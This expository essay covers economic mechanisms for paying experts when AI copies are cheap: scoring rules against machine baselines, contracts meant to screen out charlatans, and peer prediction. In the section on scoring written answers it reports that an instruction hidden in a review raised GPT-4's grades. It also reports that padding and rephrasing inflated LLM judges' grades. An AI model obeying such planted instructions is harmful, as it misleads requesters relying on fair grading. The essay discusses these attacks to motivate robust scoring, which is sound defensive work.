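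The experts bid for this contract, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one specialist can produce information worth $10 for $4 of effort, and another can produce it for $6. The first bids $6 and the second bids $4, so the more efficient specialist wins, pays $4 and keeps $2 on average. The requester ends up with $4, as much as if it employed the other specialist and could watch her work. A copyist expects to earn nothing from the contract and has no reason to bid. But the auction hires only one expert, so the requester can't combine what several of them know.

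The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule pays several experts who forecast in turn. The requester opens with the machine's forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Each forecaster later receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

Suppose a cardiologist moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.90 and a statistician then moves it to 0.60. If the drug passes, the cardiologist earns 0.08 and the statistician loses 0.15. If it fails, the cardiologist loses 0.32 and the statistician earns 0.45. The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the requester pays only for the improvement from 0.70 to 0.60, and pays at most 0.49 in total. Each forecaster faces a proper scoring rule with a baseline she can't change. A copyist who resubmits the current forecast earns nothing. A copyist who moves the cardiologist's 0.90 back to the chatbot's 0.70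 expects to lose 0.04 if the cardiologist was right.

The requester's subsidy matters because, as Braverman and Oshri point out, an ordinary prediction market, where traders can only win money from each other, seems to have no equilibrium in which anyone pays for research. But in a market scoring rule everyone sees the earlier forecasts, so the requester gets one improved forecast instead of several independent opinions, and an expert who discovers a fact an hour after someone else has used it earns nothing for it.

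### Where baseline payment fails

Most people who answer questions for a living won't accept a contract under which they may owe money. Suppose the investor therefore pays zero whenever the score above the baseline is negative. Someone who knows nothing beyond the chatbot's 0.70 can then report a probability of 0. He earns 0.49 in the 30% of cases where the drug fails and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.147. The specialist averages less, 0.096, if she reports honestly.

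No other proper rule avoids this problem. If pay can't be negative and the copyist's expected pay must be zero, then a report of 0.70 must pay nothing whether the drug passes or fails. Someone who believes the probability is 0.70 would then expect to earn more from any report that sometimes pays something, and so would no longer report honestly. A flat fee of 0.91 would cover every possible loss here, but copyists would collect it too.

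A requester can reduce the problem by adding up the scores over many questions and applying the floor only to the total. Over 100 questions like this one, the specialist expects a total of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.65, and will rarely finish below zero. Someone who always reported 0 would expect −49. Taking a deposit at the start also works, but it excludes experts who can't afford it. Contracts that test a claim to expertise before the work starts also address this problem.

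Outcomes may also be slow to arrive. If each trial takes six months, collecting 68 results from one specialist may take years. The requester may have an early but imperfect indicator, such as an interim result. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to score forecasts against such an indicator when its error rates are known. For example, an indicator might be wrong 10% of the time, whether the true outcome is a pass or a failure. When the indicator is positive, the requester pays (0.9 × S₁ − 0.1 × S₀)/0.8, where S₁ and S₀ are the scores for a pass and a failure. When it is negative, the requester swaps S₁ and S₀ in the formula. The errors cancel on average, so the forecaster expects the same payment as she would from the true outcome.

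The correction makes each score noisier, so the method needs about 124 questions instead of 68. It also requires that, for a given true answer, the indicator's errors be unrelated to the forecaster's report. A language model's verdict would therefore be a poor indicator, because a forecaster who copies answers from a model is likely to share its mistakes.

The baseline can also be poor. Suppose the chatbot gives some drugs a 0.70 chance of passing, but only 60% of them pass. Anyone who notices this can report 0.60 and earn 0.01 a question, a quarter of the specialist's gain, without knowing anything about the drugs. A requester should therefore correct the machine's forecasts against past outcomes before using them as a baseline.

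A copyist may also have a better model than the requester. If that model moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.90 or 0.50, as the specialist does, the copyist earns the same 0.04. The requester can't tell the copyist from the specialist by their scores alone.

Systems that forecast better than plain models are easy to get. Cassi AI, a company that enters forecasting competitions, has software that breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, discusses an estimate that systems with such additions are nine months ahead of plain models. Several people in the field thought this was too low.

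### How people and models compare

Forecasters who start from a good baseline often make it worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

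The due-date price is a slightly unfair standard because forecasters had seen only the older one. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

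The two entries that came closest to beating the due-date price were a Cassi system and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' squared error was 0.0173 lower than the market's on 57 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. An advantage of that size is valuable, but with only 57 questions it is barely distinguishable from luck. About half the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where even an excellent forecaster has little room to improve on the price.

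Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead of models by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up in November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old forecasts as the human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

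The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems in the same season. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. An AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville reversed his view of a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people.

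In these results, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice between people and machines. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best roughly matched them. A requester who used the larger team as the baseline would pay a lot to someone who just copied one of the better bots.

An expert who only matches the baseline may still have something to add, like the pharmacist who checked a more accurate machine. But if she reports only her own conclusion, her score above the baseline averages zero. To earn anything, she has to combine her knowledge with the machine's forecast, and seeing that forecast early may discourage her from doing research. One solution is to ask her for one forecast before she sees the machine's and another afterwards, then score one of the two, chosen by coin flip, so that she has a reason to take both seriously.

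### Scoring written answers

Experts often explain their judgments in writing, and a requester may want to pay for the explanation too. In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) turn a written answer into a set of small forecasts. They tried this on students' reviews of each other's homework, treating the instructor's reviews as the truth.

A language model reads all the instructor's reviews of one assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether a proof covers the simplest case. It records whether each review is positive or negative on each point, which shows how common each fault is. It then reads a student's review and marks it as positive, negative or silent on each of those points. A V-shaped rule scores each mark against the instructor's review of the same piece of homework, and the requester averages the scores.

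Suppose 80% of the proofs cover the simplest case. A student who says nothing about that case gets 0.50. Saying it is covered earns 0.625 if true and 0 if false, while saying it is missing earns 1 if true and 0.375 if false. A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.50 from all three options, so routine praise earns no more on average than saying nothing.

Wu and Hartline prove that a reviewer who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect more than the score for "I don't know", whatever she writes and even if the language model misreads it. Her text would be the same whichever piece of homework it was about, and a proper scoring rule doesn't reward such a review, on average, more than "I don't know". Simply asking GPT-4 to grade the reviews offered no such protection, and an instruction hidden in the review, telling the model to be slightly more generous, raised scores by 0.10 to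 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best of their rules ignores topics with few distinct points, because comments on length or clarity often take little effort. In three classes, its ranking of the students correlated with their overall grades at 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the instructor's scores of the written reviews. Each class had only 12 to 24 students.

The proof doesn't cover a student who pastes the homework into a chatbot, because the chatbot has read the homework. A requester could adapt the rule by replacing each fault's frequency across the class with the chatbot's forecast for that homework. Repeating what the chatbot found would then earn nothing extra on average. The requester would need a calibrated forecast for every point, and would still need a trusted review to score against.

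A proper scoring rule can still produce scores that don't reflect what the requester values. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched among proper rules for the one closest to the instructor's scores. For individual reviews, the chosen rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for Wu and Hartline's averaged rule. The chosen rule gave little weight to remarks on clarity and much more to whether the solution was correct.

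Many companies ask a language model to compare an answer with a reference and grade it. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges agreed with human ratings better than the other methods did. But changes that added no information, such as padding, rephrasing or stronger wording, raised the grades they gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.

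The most robust alternative splits the reference into separate statements and asks a model which of them the answer supports. It then subtracts the support the answer gives to statements from an unrelated reference, so general remarks that would fit any question add nothing to the score. None of the 30 manipulations raised its scores. Its scores correlated less strongly with human ratings (0.20 to 0.47) than the judges' scores did (0.21 to 0.63). Related methods can score a text against other people's answers when no trusted reference exists.

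One of Xu and colleagues' tests comes close to copying. They had a small model write new answers from limited information, which for medical questions was little more than the question itself. Two of the judges graded these answers about one standard deviation higher than the originals. The statement-based method didn't reward them, but for medical questions it didn't mark them down significantly either.

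## Contracts that people who do not know should refuse

Paying only for improvement on a baseline gives a copyist nothing on average, but it doesn't stop him from signing up. The requester then has to wait for many results before it can tell his forecasts from a specialist's, so it would save time if he turned the work down. Long before language models existed, economists and statisticians asked whether a requester could design a test that only informed forecasters pass, or a contract that only they accept. They wanted to keep out charlatans, who claim knowledge they neither have nor can acquire. Most of their early results were negative.

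### Calibration without knowledge

One way to test a weather forecaster is to check whether she is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance, and likewise for other percentages. Her calibration score is the average squared gap between her forecasts and the actual frequencies of rain, so 0 is perfect.

A perfect calibration score proves very little. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster knows the pattern and says 100% or 0% each day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) adds a forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. She is not calibrated, because it rains on all of her 90% days, but her forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%. The Brier score, which is the average squared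 error, ranks the three more sensibly, at 0, 0.25 and 0.01 respectively.

Foster and Hart split the Brier score into the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. The constant forecaster's score of 0.25 comes entirely from refinement. Lowering the refinement score requires knowledge, because the forecaster has to sort wet days from dry ones in advance.

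A forecaster needs no knowledge to lower the calibration part of her score. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated whatever the weather does, as long as she may choose her forecasts partly at random. If she couldn't randomise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she forecast a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Randomising prevents this because the opponent has to choose the weather before learning her forecast.

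The proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. If he had to announce the odds with which he would choose each sequence of wet and dry days, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percent and be very nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, she can guarantee the same result without hearing his odds if she randomises her forecasts in the right way. Some random rule therefore keeps her very nearly calibrated against every possible sequence.

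More elaborate tests have the same weakness. As Foster and Vohra explain, Sandroni extended the result to every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a charlatan can prepare for a random mixture of the tests he might face. These proofs show only that a rule for passing exists, and Fortnow and Vohra built a test for which finding that rule would be about as hard as factoring large numbers. But simple rules for passing a plain calibration test are available to anyone.

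A proper scoring rule can show which of two forecasters is better, but not whether a single forecaster is good enough. An average squared error of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect when predicting coin tosses and very poor when predicting weather that alternates predictably between rain and sun. A requester who doesn't know how predictable the events are therefore can't set a passing score, but can still compare the forecaster with a machine on the same questions.

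The requester should first correct the machine's forecasts against past outcomes. Otherwise, someone who copies the forecasts could profit by correcting them himself. Foster and Hart prove that it is enough to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the machine gave the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the machine's calibration score.

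### Why the ignorant can accept what experts accept

Unlike a simple pass-or-fail test, a contract can make charlatans pay for being wrong. Suppose a requester asks which result of a drug trial is more likely, then pays $11 if the predicted result occurs and charges $10 if it doesn't. A specialist who knows the true probability always expects to gain. Even if success and failure are equally likely, she expects to gain $0.50, which is half of $11 minus half of $10.

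A charlatan who fears the worst can toss a coin to choose his answer. He won't always answer "pass", because the drug might be certain to fail, but with a coin he is right half the time whatever the drug does, so he also expects to gain $0.50. If the requester cuts the prize to $9, the coin-tosser expects to lose $0.50 and refuses, as does a specialist who knows that the odds are even.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, proved that if a contract gives an informed expert an expected gain at every probability, a charlatan can get one too by choosing his report at random in a suitable way. This holds even under assumptions that make the requester's task easier: informed experts always tell the truth, the requester is willing to pay large sums, and the charlatan accepts only if he expects to gain under every possible probability. The result also holds for long sequences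 of outcomes, provided the payments can't grow without limit.

The argument again uses a game, this time against an opponent who picks the probability of success. Whatever probability he picks, reporting it honestly earns money on average. By the minimax theorem, there is then one way of choosing a report at random that earns money on average against every probability. The opponent can't prevent this by randomising, because an even lottery between a 90% and a 50% chance of success is a 70% chance, and by assumption the contract also rewards an expert who knows that the chance is 70%.

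The requester might instead ask the expert to rule something out. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, turned this idea into a contract. Suppose an urn contains balls of n colours, and the expert must name a colour that she predicts won't be drawn. She receives u, and pays d if that colour is drawn. At least one colour has a chance of 1/n or less, so an expert who has looked inside the urn will always accept if u is at least d/n. But a charlatan who names a colour at random will accept too, because his risk is exactly 1/n whatever the urn contains. With four colours and a penalty of 20, for example, the smallest payment that every informed expert would accept is 5, and the charlatan would also accept it.

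Olszewski and Sandroni found the same weakness when the expert has to predict an endless sequence of outcomes. They also found a contract that only informed experts accept, which bases its penalty on a different test, but it assumes the requester can keep testing indefinitely. Foster and Vohra note that an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail a related test.

### Limiting what the truth can be

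These results require the contract to attract an expert at every possible probability. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) drop that requirement in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*. They show that screening can work if the requester knows that the true probability belongs to a limited set with suitable gaps.

For example, suppose a drug's chance of passing is either 0.90 or 0.50, depending on how it works in the body, and the machine's forecast is 0.70. The requester pays for improvement on that forecast under the quadratic rule and charges a fee of 0.005. A specialist who knows how the drug works expects to earn 0.04 before the fee and 0.035 after it, whichever chance is the true one. A charlatan who reports 0.70 loses the fee. If he tosses a coin to choose between reporting 0.90 and 0.50, he expects to lose 0.04 plus the fee. No other strategy can guarantee him a gain, because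 the two possible chances average to the machine's forecast.

The contract works because the true chance cannot be exactly 0.70. If it could, an expert who knew the chance was 0.70 would refuse along with the charlatan. Babaioff and colleagues argue that losing such an expert needn't matter, because knowing a probability doesn't make someone valuable to the requester. In this example, she would only confirm the number the requester already has. A requester that wanted her confirmation as a check on the machine would have to pay for it some other way.

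Similar restrictions make other tests possible. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) consider processes that an observer can eventually learn from data, like those in ordinary statistics. The expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, and an uninformed person can't manipulate this test. In Stewart's version, the requester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a true expert. A machine's forecasts could supply these beliefs, but the test would then be only as good as the forecasts.

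### Setting experts against each other

A requester can also compare several forecasters. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), the requester collects all the months in which one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster will fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass in the long run. If such a forecaster is present, a charlatan fails except under a set of true processes that is small in a technical sense.

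*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) also shows that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed. The earlier argument no longer holds because the charlatan now competes with someone who knows whether the chance is 90% or 50%. His best forecast may be 70%, but it will lose to hers in either case.

Comparison is much weaker if nobody is informed. Foster and Vohra cite a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test without coordinating. Two charlatans can almost never both pass Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test, but some true experts fail it too. Comparing two people who copy from the same model shows no more than testing one of them, because they never disagree.

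*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) turns the comparison into a contract that needs only one outcome. Each of two forecasters receives her quadratic score minus her rival's, plus a small bonus. In the drug example, with a bonus of 0.01, a specialist paired with a copyist expects to gain 0.05 and the copyist expects to lose 0.03. An uninformed forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case refuses it because his rival might be informed.

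But two copyists who both submit 0.70 collect 0.01 each with no risk. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that uninformed forecasters with identical forecasts always get paid. A copyist who considers his expected payment instead of the worst case should accept the contract if he thinks the chance that his rival is a specialist is less than one in four. That belief may well be reasonable on an open platform full of copyists.

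### Experts who can find things out

In most of this work, an expert already knows the right probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) instead define expertise as the ability to find things out. Their expert may start out as unsure as a charlatan, but only she can investigate, at a cost.

They prove that even with this definition, no contract achieves strong screening, in which every expert accepts and every charlatan refuses. This is because people who already feel certain see no point in investigating, so an expert and a charlatan who are certain of the same thing will make the same choice.

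Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a requester can still deter charlatans who are unsure enough. The requester offers the contract from the urn example, paying u, asking which outcome is least likely, and charging d if that outcome happens. Their example has two possible outcomes and two models of the world. One model gives the first outcome a probability of 3/4, and the other gives the second outcome 3/4. The expert can run a pilot study that identifies the correct model 3/4 of the time.

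Suppose the study costs 1, the penalty d is 20 and the payment u is 9.75. A charlatan who finds both models equally likely gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Whichever outcome he names, his expected payoff is 9.75 − 20 × 1/2 = −0.25, so he should refuse. Tossing a coin to choose doesn't help, because he still has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty.

An expert with the same initial belief runs the study and names the outcome that the favoured model makes unlikely. She pays the penalty if that outcome occurs, which can happen in two ways. The study may be right and the unlikely outcome occurs anyway, with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. Or the study may be wrong and the outcome she named is actually the likely one, with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Her risk of paying the penalty is therefore 3/8. She expects 9.75 − 20 × 3/8 − 1 = 1.25, so she should accept.

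The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply here, because it covers only contracts that attract experts who know the odds are even and can't improve on them. This payment is too low to attract anyone who stays at even odds, but the expert can improve on those odds by running the study first.

A charlatan refuses only if he gives the less likely outcome a probability above u/d, which is 0.4875 here, so he must put the chance that the first model is correct between 47.5% and 52.5%. One who is 90% sure of a model, for no good reason, gives the less likely outcome a probability of only 0.30 and expects to earn 3.75. If he is mistaken about how much he knows, he will lose money over many contracts, but in the meantime the requester is relying on his answers.

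Lowering the payment to 8.60 deters charlatans whose belief is between 36% and 64%. The expert still accepts because the study keeps her risk at 3/8 whichever model is correct, but her expected profit falls to 0.10. Raising the penalty and the payment together deters a wider range of beliefs, but the range cannot exceed 25% to 75% if experts at even odds are to accept.

The penalty d must also be large relative to the cost of research. The study lowers the expert's risk by 1/8, so it saves her d/8 on average. Unless that saving exceeds the cost of the study, no payment can both attract her and deter a charlatan at even odds. If the study costs 1, the penalty must exceed 8. If it took a week of a specialist's time, she would have to risk more than eight weeks' pay.

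The calculation assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay. The expert's average of 1.25 comes from gaining 8.75 five times in eight and losing 11.25 three times in eight. Many competent specialists would refuse that gamble, while a reckless charlatan might like the risk. The requester must also be able to collect the penalty. Someone who works under a false name and disappears after a wrong answer keeps the 9.75, so without a deposit the contract attracts him whatever he knows.

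### When the charlatan has a model

Suppose a charlatan has a language model that can replace the pilot study by reading the earlier trials and working out which model of the world fits them better. If it is also right 3/4 of the time and costs almost nothing, he runs the same risk as the expert and expects to earn 2.25. This is more than she expects to earn, because he doesn't pay for the study.

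A charlatan who can acquire information through a language model is no longer a charlatan in the theory's terms. Whitmeyer and Zhang define the expert by what she can find out, and their argument holds whether she reads the trials herself or has a machine read them. The contract therefore screens for access to information, not for being human. This is an inference from their theorem, which doesn't deal with language models.

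The requester can respond by running the model itself and lowering the payment. If the penalty stays at 20, someone who relies on the model's study has a 3/8 chance of incurring it, so he should refuse any payment below 7.5. The table shows what different people expect to earn at that penalty, after the cost of research.

| Source of the answer | Risk of the penalty | Payment of 9.75 | Payment of 7.25 |
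|---|---|---|---|
| No information, even odds | 50% | −0.25 | −2.75 |
| The model's study, right 3/4 of the time, free | 37.5% | +2.25 | −0.25 |
| Own study, right 3/4 of the time, cost 1 | 37.5% | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Own study, right 9/10 of the time, cost 1 | 30% | +2.75 | +0.25 |

At the lower payment, only the specialist with the more accurate study should accept, though overconfident people may still do so. The requester can also worry less about what copyists believe, because it can see the model's answer and calculate what someone who trusts that answer would expect to earn.

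The new contract also deters a specialist whose own study is only as accurate as the model's, even if her errors are independent of it. If the two studies agree, she names the same outcome she would have named from the model's study alone. If they disagree, both outcomes are equally likely, so switching doesn't improve her odds. Her study therefore doesn't lower her risk of losing the bet, although agreement would raise the probability that the model's study is right from 75% to 90%. A requester that wants this check has to pay instead for her probability estimate, or for her own answer collected separately.

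The lower payment doesn't keep out a copyist whose model is better than the requester's. If his model's study is right nine times in ten and costs him nothing, he expects to earn 1.25, five times as much as the specialist who does equally accurate work herself.

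## Paying by agreement with others when no truth will come out

Scoring rules and bets both require a known outcome, which many judgments never have. If a hospital lowers a dose because a pharmacist called it unsafe, nobody finds out what the original dose would have done. The requester can still ask several people the same question and pay each according to how their answer relates to the others', which is called peer prediction.

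Suppose the hospital asks pharmacists to check a large batch of prescriptions and call each dose safe or unsafe. In fact, 90% of the doses are safe. A pharmacist who does the check gets the right result 80% of the time, whether the dose is safe or not, and pharmacists make mistakes independently of one another.

### Scoring one question at a time

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays 1 if two people give the same answer and 0 if they don't. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in their ESP game, in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched.

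With the pharmacists, this rule discourages honesty where the hospital needs it most. When a pharmacist's check indicates that a dose is unsafe, there is only a 31% chance that it is, because unsafe doses are rare and checks sometimes go wrong. There is a 38% chance that a colleague's check will also indicate "unsafe", so she is more likely to be paid if she writes "safe". The pharmacists could also all write "safe" without opening a file. They would then match every time, compared with 68% of the time if they reported honestly.

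*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) solved the first problem by treating each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer. In the example, if the pharmacist's check finds "unsafe", there is a 62% chance that a colleague will say "safe". If it finds "safe", the chance is 78%. The requester uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast implied by the pharmacist's answer against the colleague's actual answer. Under the quadratic rule, a pharmacist whose check finds "unsafe" expects a score of 0.763 if she reports it and 0.735 if she writes "safe". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the requester can scale up the payments until the check is worth its cost.

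To calculate those forecasts, the requester has to know in advance how common unsafe doses are and how accurate pharmacists are. The rule also has a second, uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports don't depend on what anyone found. If every colleague writes "safe", a pharmacist earns 0.953 by doing the same and 0.852 by writing "unsafe", so nobody has a reason to check anything. This equilibrium also pays better than honesty, which earns 0.813 on average. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

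Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people for more than their answers. Each respondent also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average share predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

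Suppose many pharmacists check a dose that really is unsafe, and about 80% of them say so. Those who say "unsafe" predict that 38% of the others will say the same, and the rest predict 22%, so the average prediction is 34%. "Unsafe" is much more common than predicted and scores 0.85, while "safe" scores −1.17. If the dose is safe, "safe" scores 0.07 and "unsafe" −0.19. A pharmacist who finds the dose unsafe doesn't know whether it really is, but given her result the chance is 31%. She therefore expects to score 0.13 for reporting her result and −0.31 for writing "safe", so she does better by being honest even though she expects most of her colleagues to disagree with her.

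The requester no longer needs to know how common unsafe doses are, but the respondents must share background beliefs about it. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee also requires very many people per question, which is unaffordable when each answer takes paid work. A later version by Witkowski and Parkes works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that it pays the maximum when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

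### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule relies on requesters usually having many similar questions. A worker earns 1 if she and a colleague agree on one question, and loses 1 if her answer to a second question matches the colleague's answer to a third. Since the second and third questions are unrelated, such a match reflects only how often the two people give each answer.

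Pharmacists who always write "safe" now earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest pharmacists agree on 68% of doses, and their answers on unrelated doses would match 61.5% of the time, so they earn 0.065 on average. The rule also rewards reporting rare findings. When a pharmacist finds a dose unsafe, there is a 38% chance that her colleague will say the same about it, compared with 26% for a dose picked at random. She expects to gain 0.125 by reporting her result and to lose 0.125 by writing "safe".

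In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, people choose how hard to work. Someone who makes no effort is right half the time, and someone who tries reaches their own maximum accuracy, which the requester doesn't need to know. They prove that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. If each question has even a small chance of going to a trusted person who answers honestly and is right more than half the time, this honest, full-effort equilibrium is essentially the only one.

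Their proof covers questions with two possible answers. With more than two, one person's answer can make a different answer from another person more likely. Suppose two teachers grade the same essays as low, medium or high, and their honest grades occur together as follows.

| | Second teacher: low | Second teacher: medium | Second teacher: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher: low | 30% | 6% | 4% | 40% |
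| First teacher: medium | 6% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| First teacher: high | 4% | 12% | 14% | 30% |

If only exact matches count, honest teachers earn 0.22 on average after the subtraction. They would earn 0.28 if they both called every medium essay high, so the rule pays them more for reporting less information.

Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule they call correlated agreement. The requester finds which pairs of grades occur together more often than they would by chance. One medium and one high grade do, at 12% against 9%, so the requester counts that pair as agreement too. Honest teachers now also earn 0.28. Shnayder and colleagues prove that under this rule no way of reporting pays more than honesty, and that honesty pays more than any report made without looking at the work. They call this informed truthfulness. It allows ties, and in this example teachers still earn 0.28 if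 they call medium essays high. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative relations to the others. Medium and high have the same pattern here, so teachers have no financial reason to distinguish them.

Correlated agreement requires the requester to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, or to estimate this from a large number of answers. Exact matching can't always replace it in practice, because Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades on a large online course platform broke the condition that makes exact matching safe. When a question has only two possible answers, correlated agreement is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

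*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a rule that needs no such knowledge. For yes-or-no questions, two workers answer the same set of at least four questions, which the requester splits into two groups. In each group, the requester counts the questions on which both said yes (*a*), both said no (*d*), and the two kinds of disagreement (*b* and *c*). The requester then calculates *ad* − *bc* for each group and pays each worker the product of the two results. In one of Kong's examples, two people who tend to contradict each other get −6 in one group and −4 in the other, so each earns 24. The rule rewards them because each person's answers help to predict the other's.

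The quantity *ad* − *bc* is the determinant of the table of counts. When there are more than two possible answers, the requester uses the determinant of a larger table. A worker who alters her answers at random multiplies the determinant's average by a number between −1 and 1. For a pharmacist who reverses 10% of her answers, that number is 0.8 in each of the two groups, so she keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of her average pay. For a worker who always gives the same answer, it is zero. Honest reporting therefore earns at least as much on average as any other way of reporting, whatever the other workers do. Kong calls this dominant truthfulness, and earlier rules achieved it only with an infinite number of questions.

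Kong's proof assumes that the questions are similar and that workers treat them all the same way and don't communicate. If there are also at least three informative workers whose errors are independent given the truth, the payments rank workers by how closely their answers follow the truth, even though the requester never sees it.

### Tests with people

The most direct test of Prelec's rule used made-up words. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One-third of the items were invented. In the study, the rule heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Honest answers took no work in this test, so it provides little evidence about whether the rule would make a pharmacist check a dose. The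 test also wouldn't expose someone copying from a chatbot today, because a chatbot can identify the real scientific terms.

Experiments have had mixed results on how often people settle on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues call a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues compelling evidence that the problem is real. Faltings and colleagues didn't find it in a study from the same year, but their participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes it harder to settle on the same one. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

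The theoretical guarantee that honesty pays most seems to matter here. In a separate paper, Shnayder and co-authors modelled a population whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy has been paying best. Honesty was much more stable under rules that pay more for it than for the alternatives.

Liu and Chen also tested whether other people's answers can replace the truth for finding out who is accurate. They scored each report against another worker's answer, using their correction for imperfect indicators with error rates estimated from the workers' answers. On seven sets of human judgments, this ranked reports much as scoring against the correct answers did. Their 2018 paper predates chatbots that people could get answers from, and the correction fails if workers copy the same model.

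### How many questions a score needs

There is a lower limit on how many questions a requester must ask. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) considers all payment rules that use a fixed number of questions, pay nothing on average for unrelated answers, and never reward workers for altering their answers at random. With *n* possible answers, such a rule needs at least 2*n* questions to pay anything on average, so a five-point scale needs ten. If one worker uses a five-point scale and the other answers yes or no, no such rule can give the first worker a positive average payment.

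Even above this minimum, payments depend heavily on luck. In Kong's determinant rule, some of the luck comes from how the questions happen to fall into the two groups. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, remove it by averaging over every possible order of the questions, which leaves the average payment unchanged. With four yes-or-no questions, and payments scaled so that the highest possible average is 1, the result is a short list:

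- Two workers earn 2.67 each if they both say yes to two questions and both say no to the other two. They earn the same if they disagree on all four, with each saying yes twice.
- They lose 1.33 each if all four combinations of answers occur once.
- They earn nothing in any other case.

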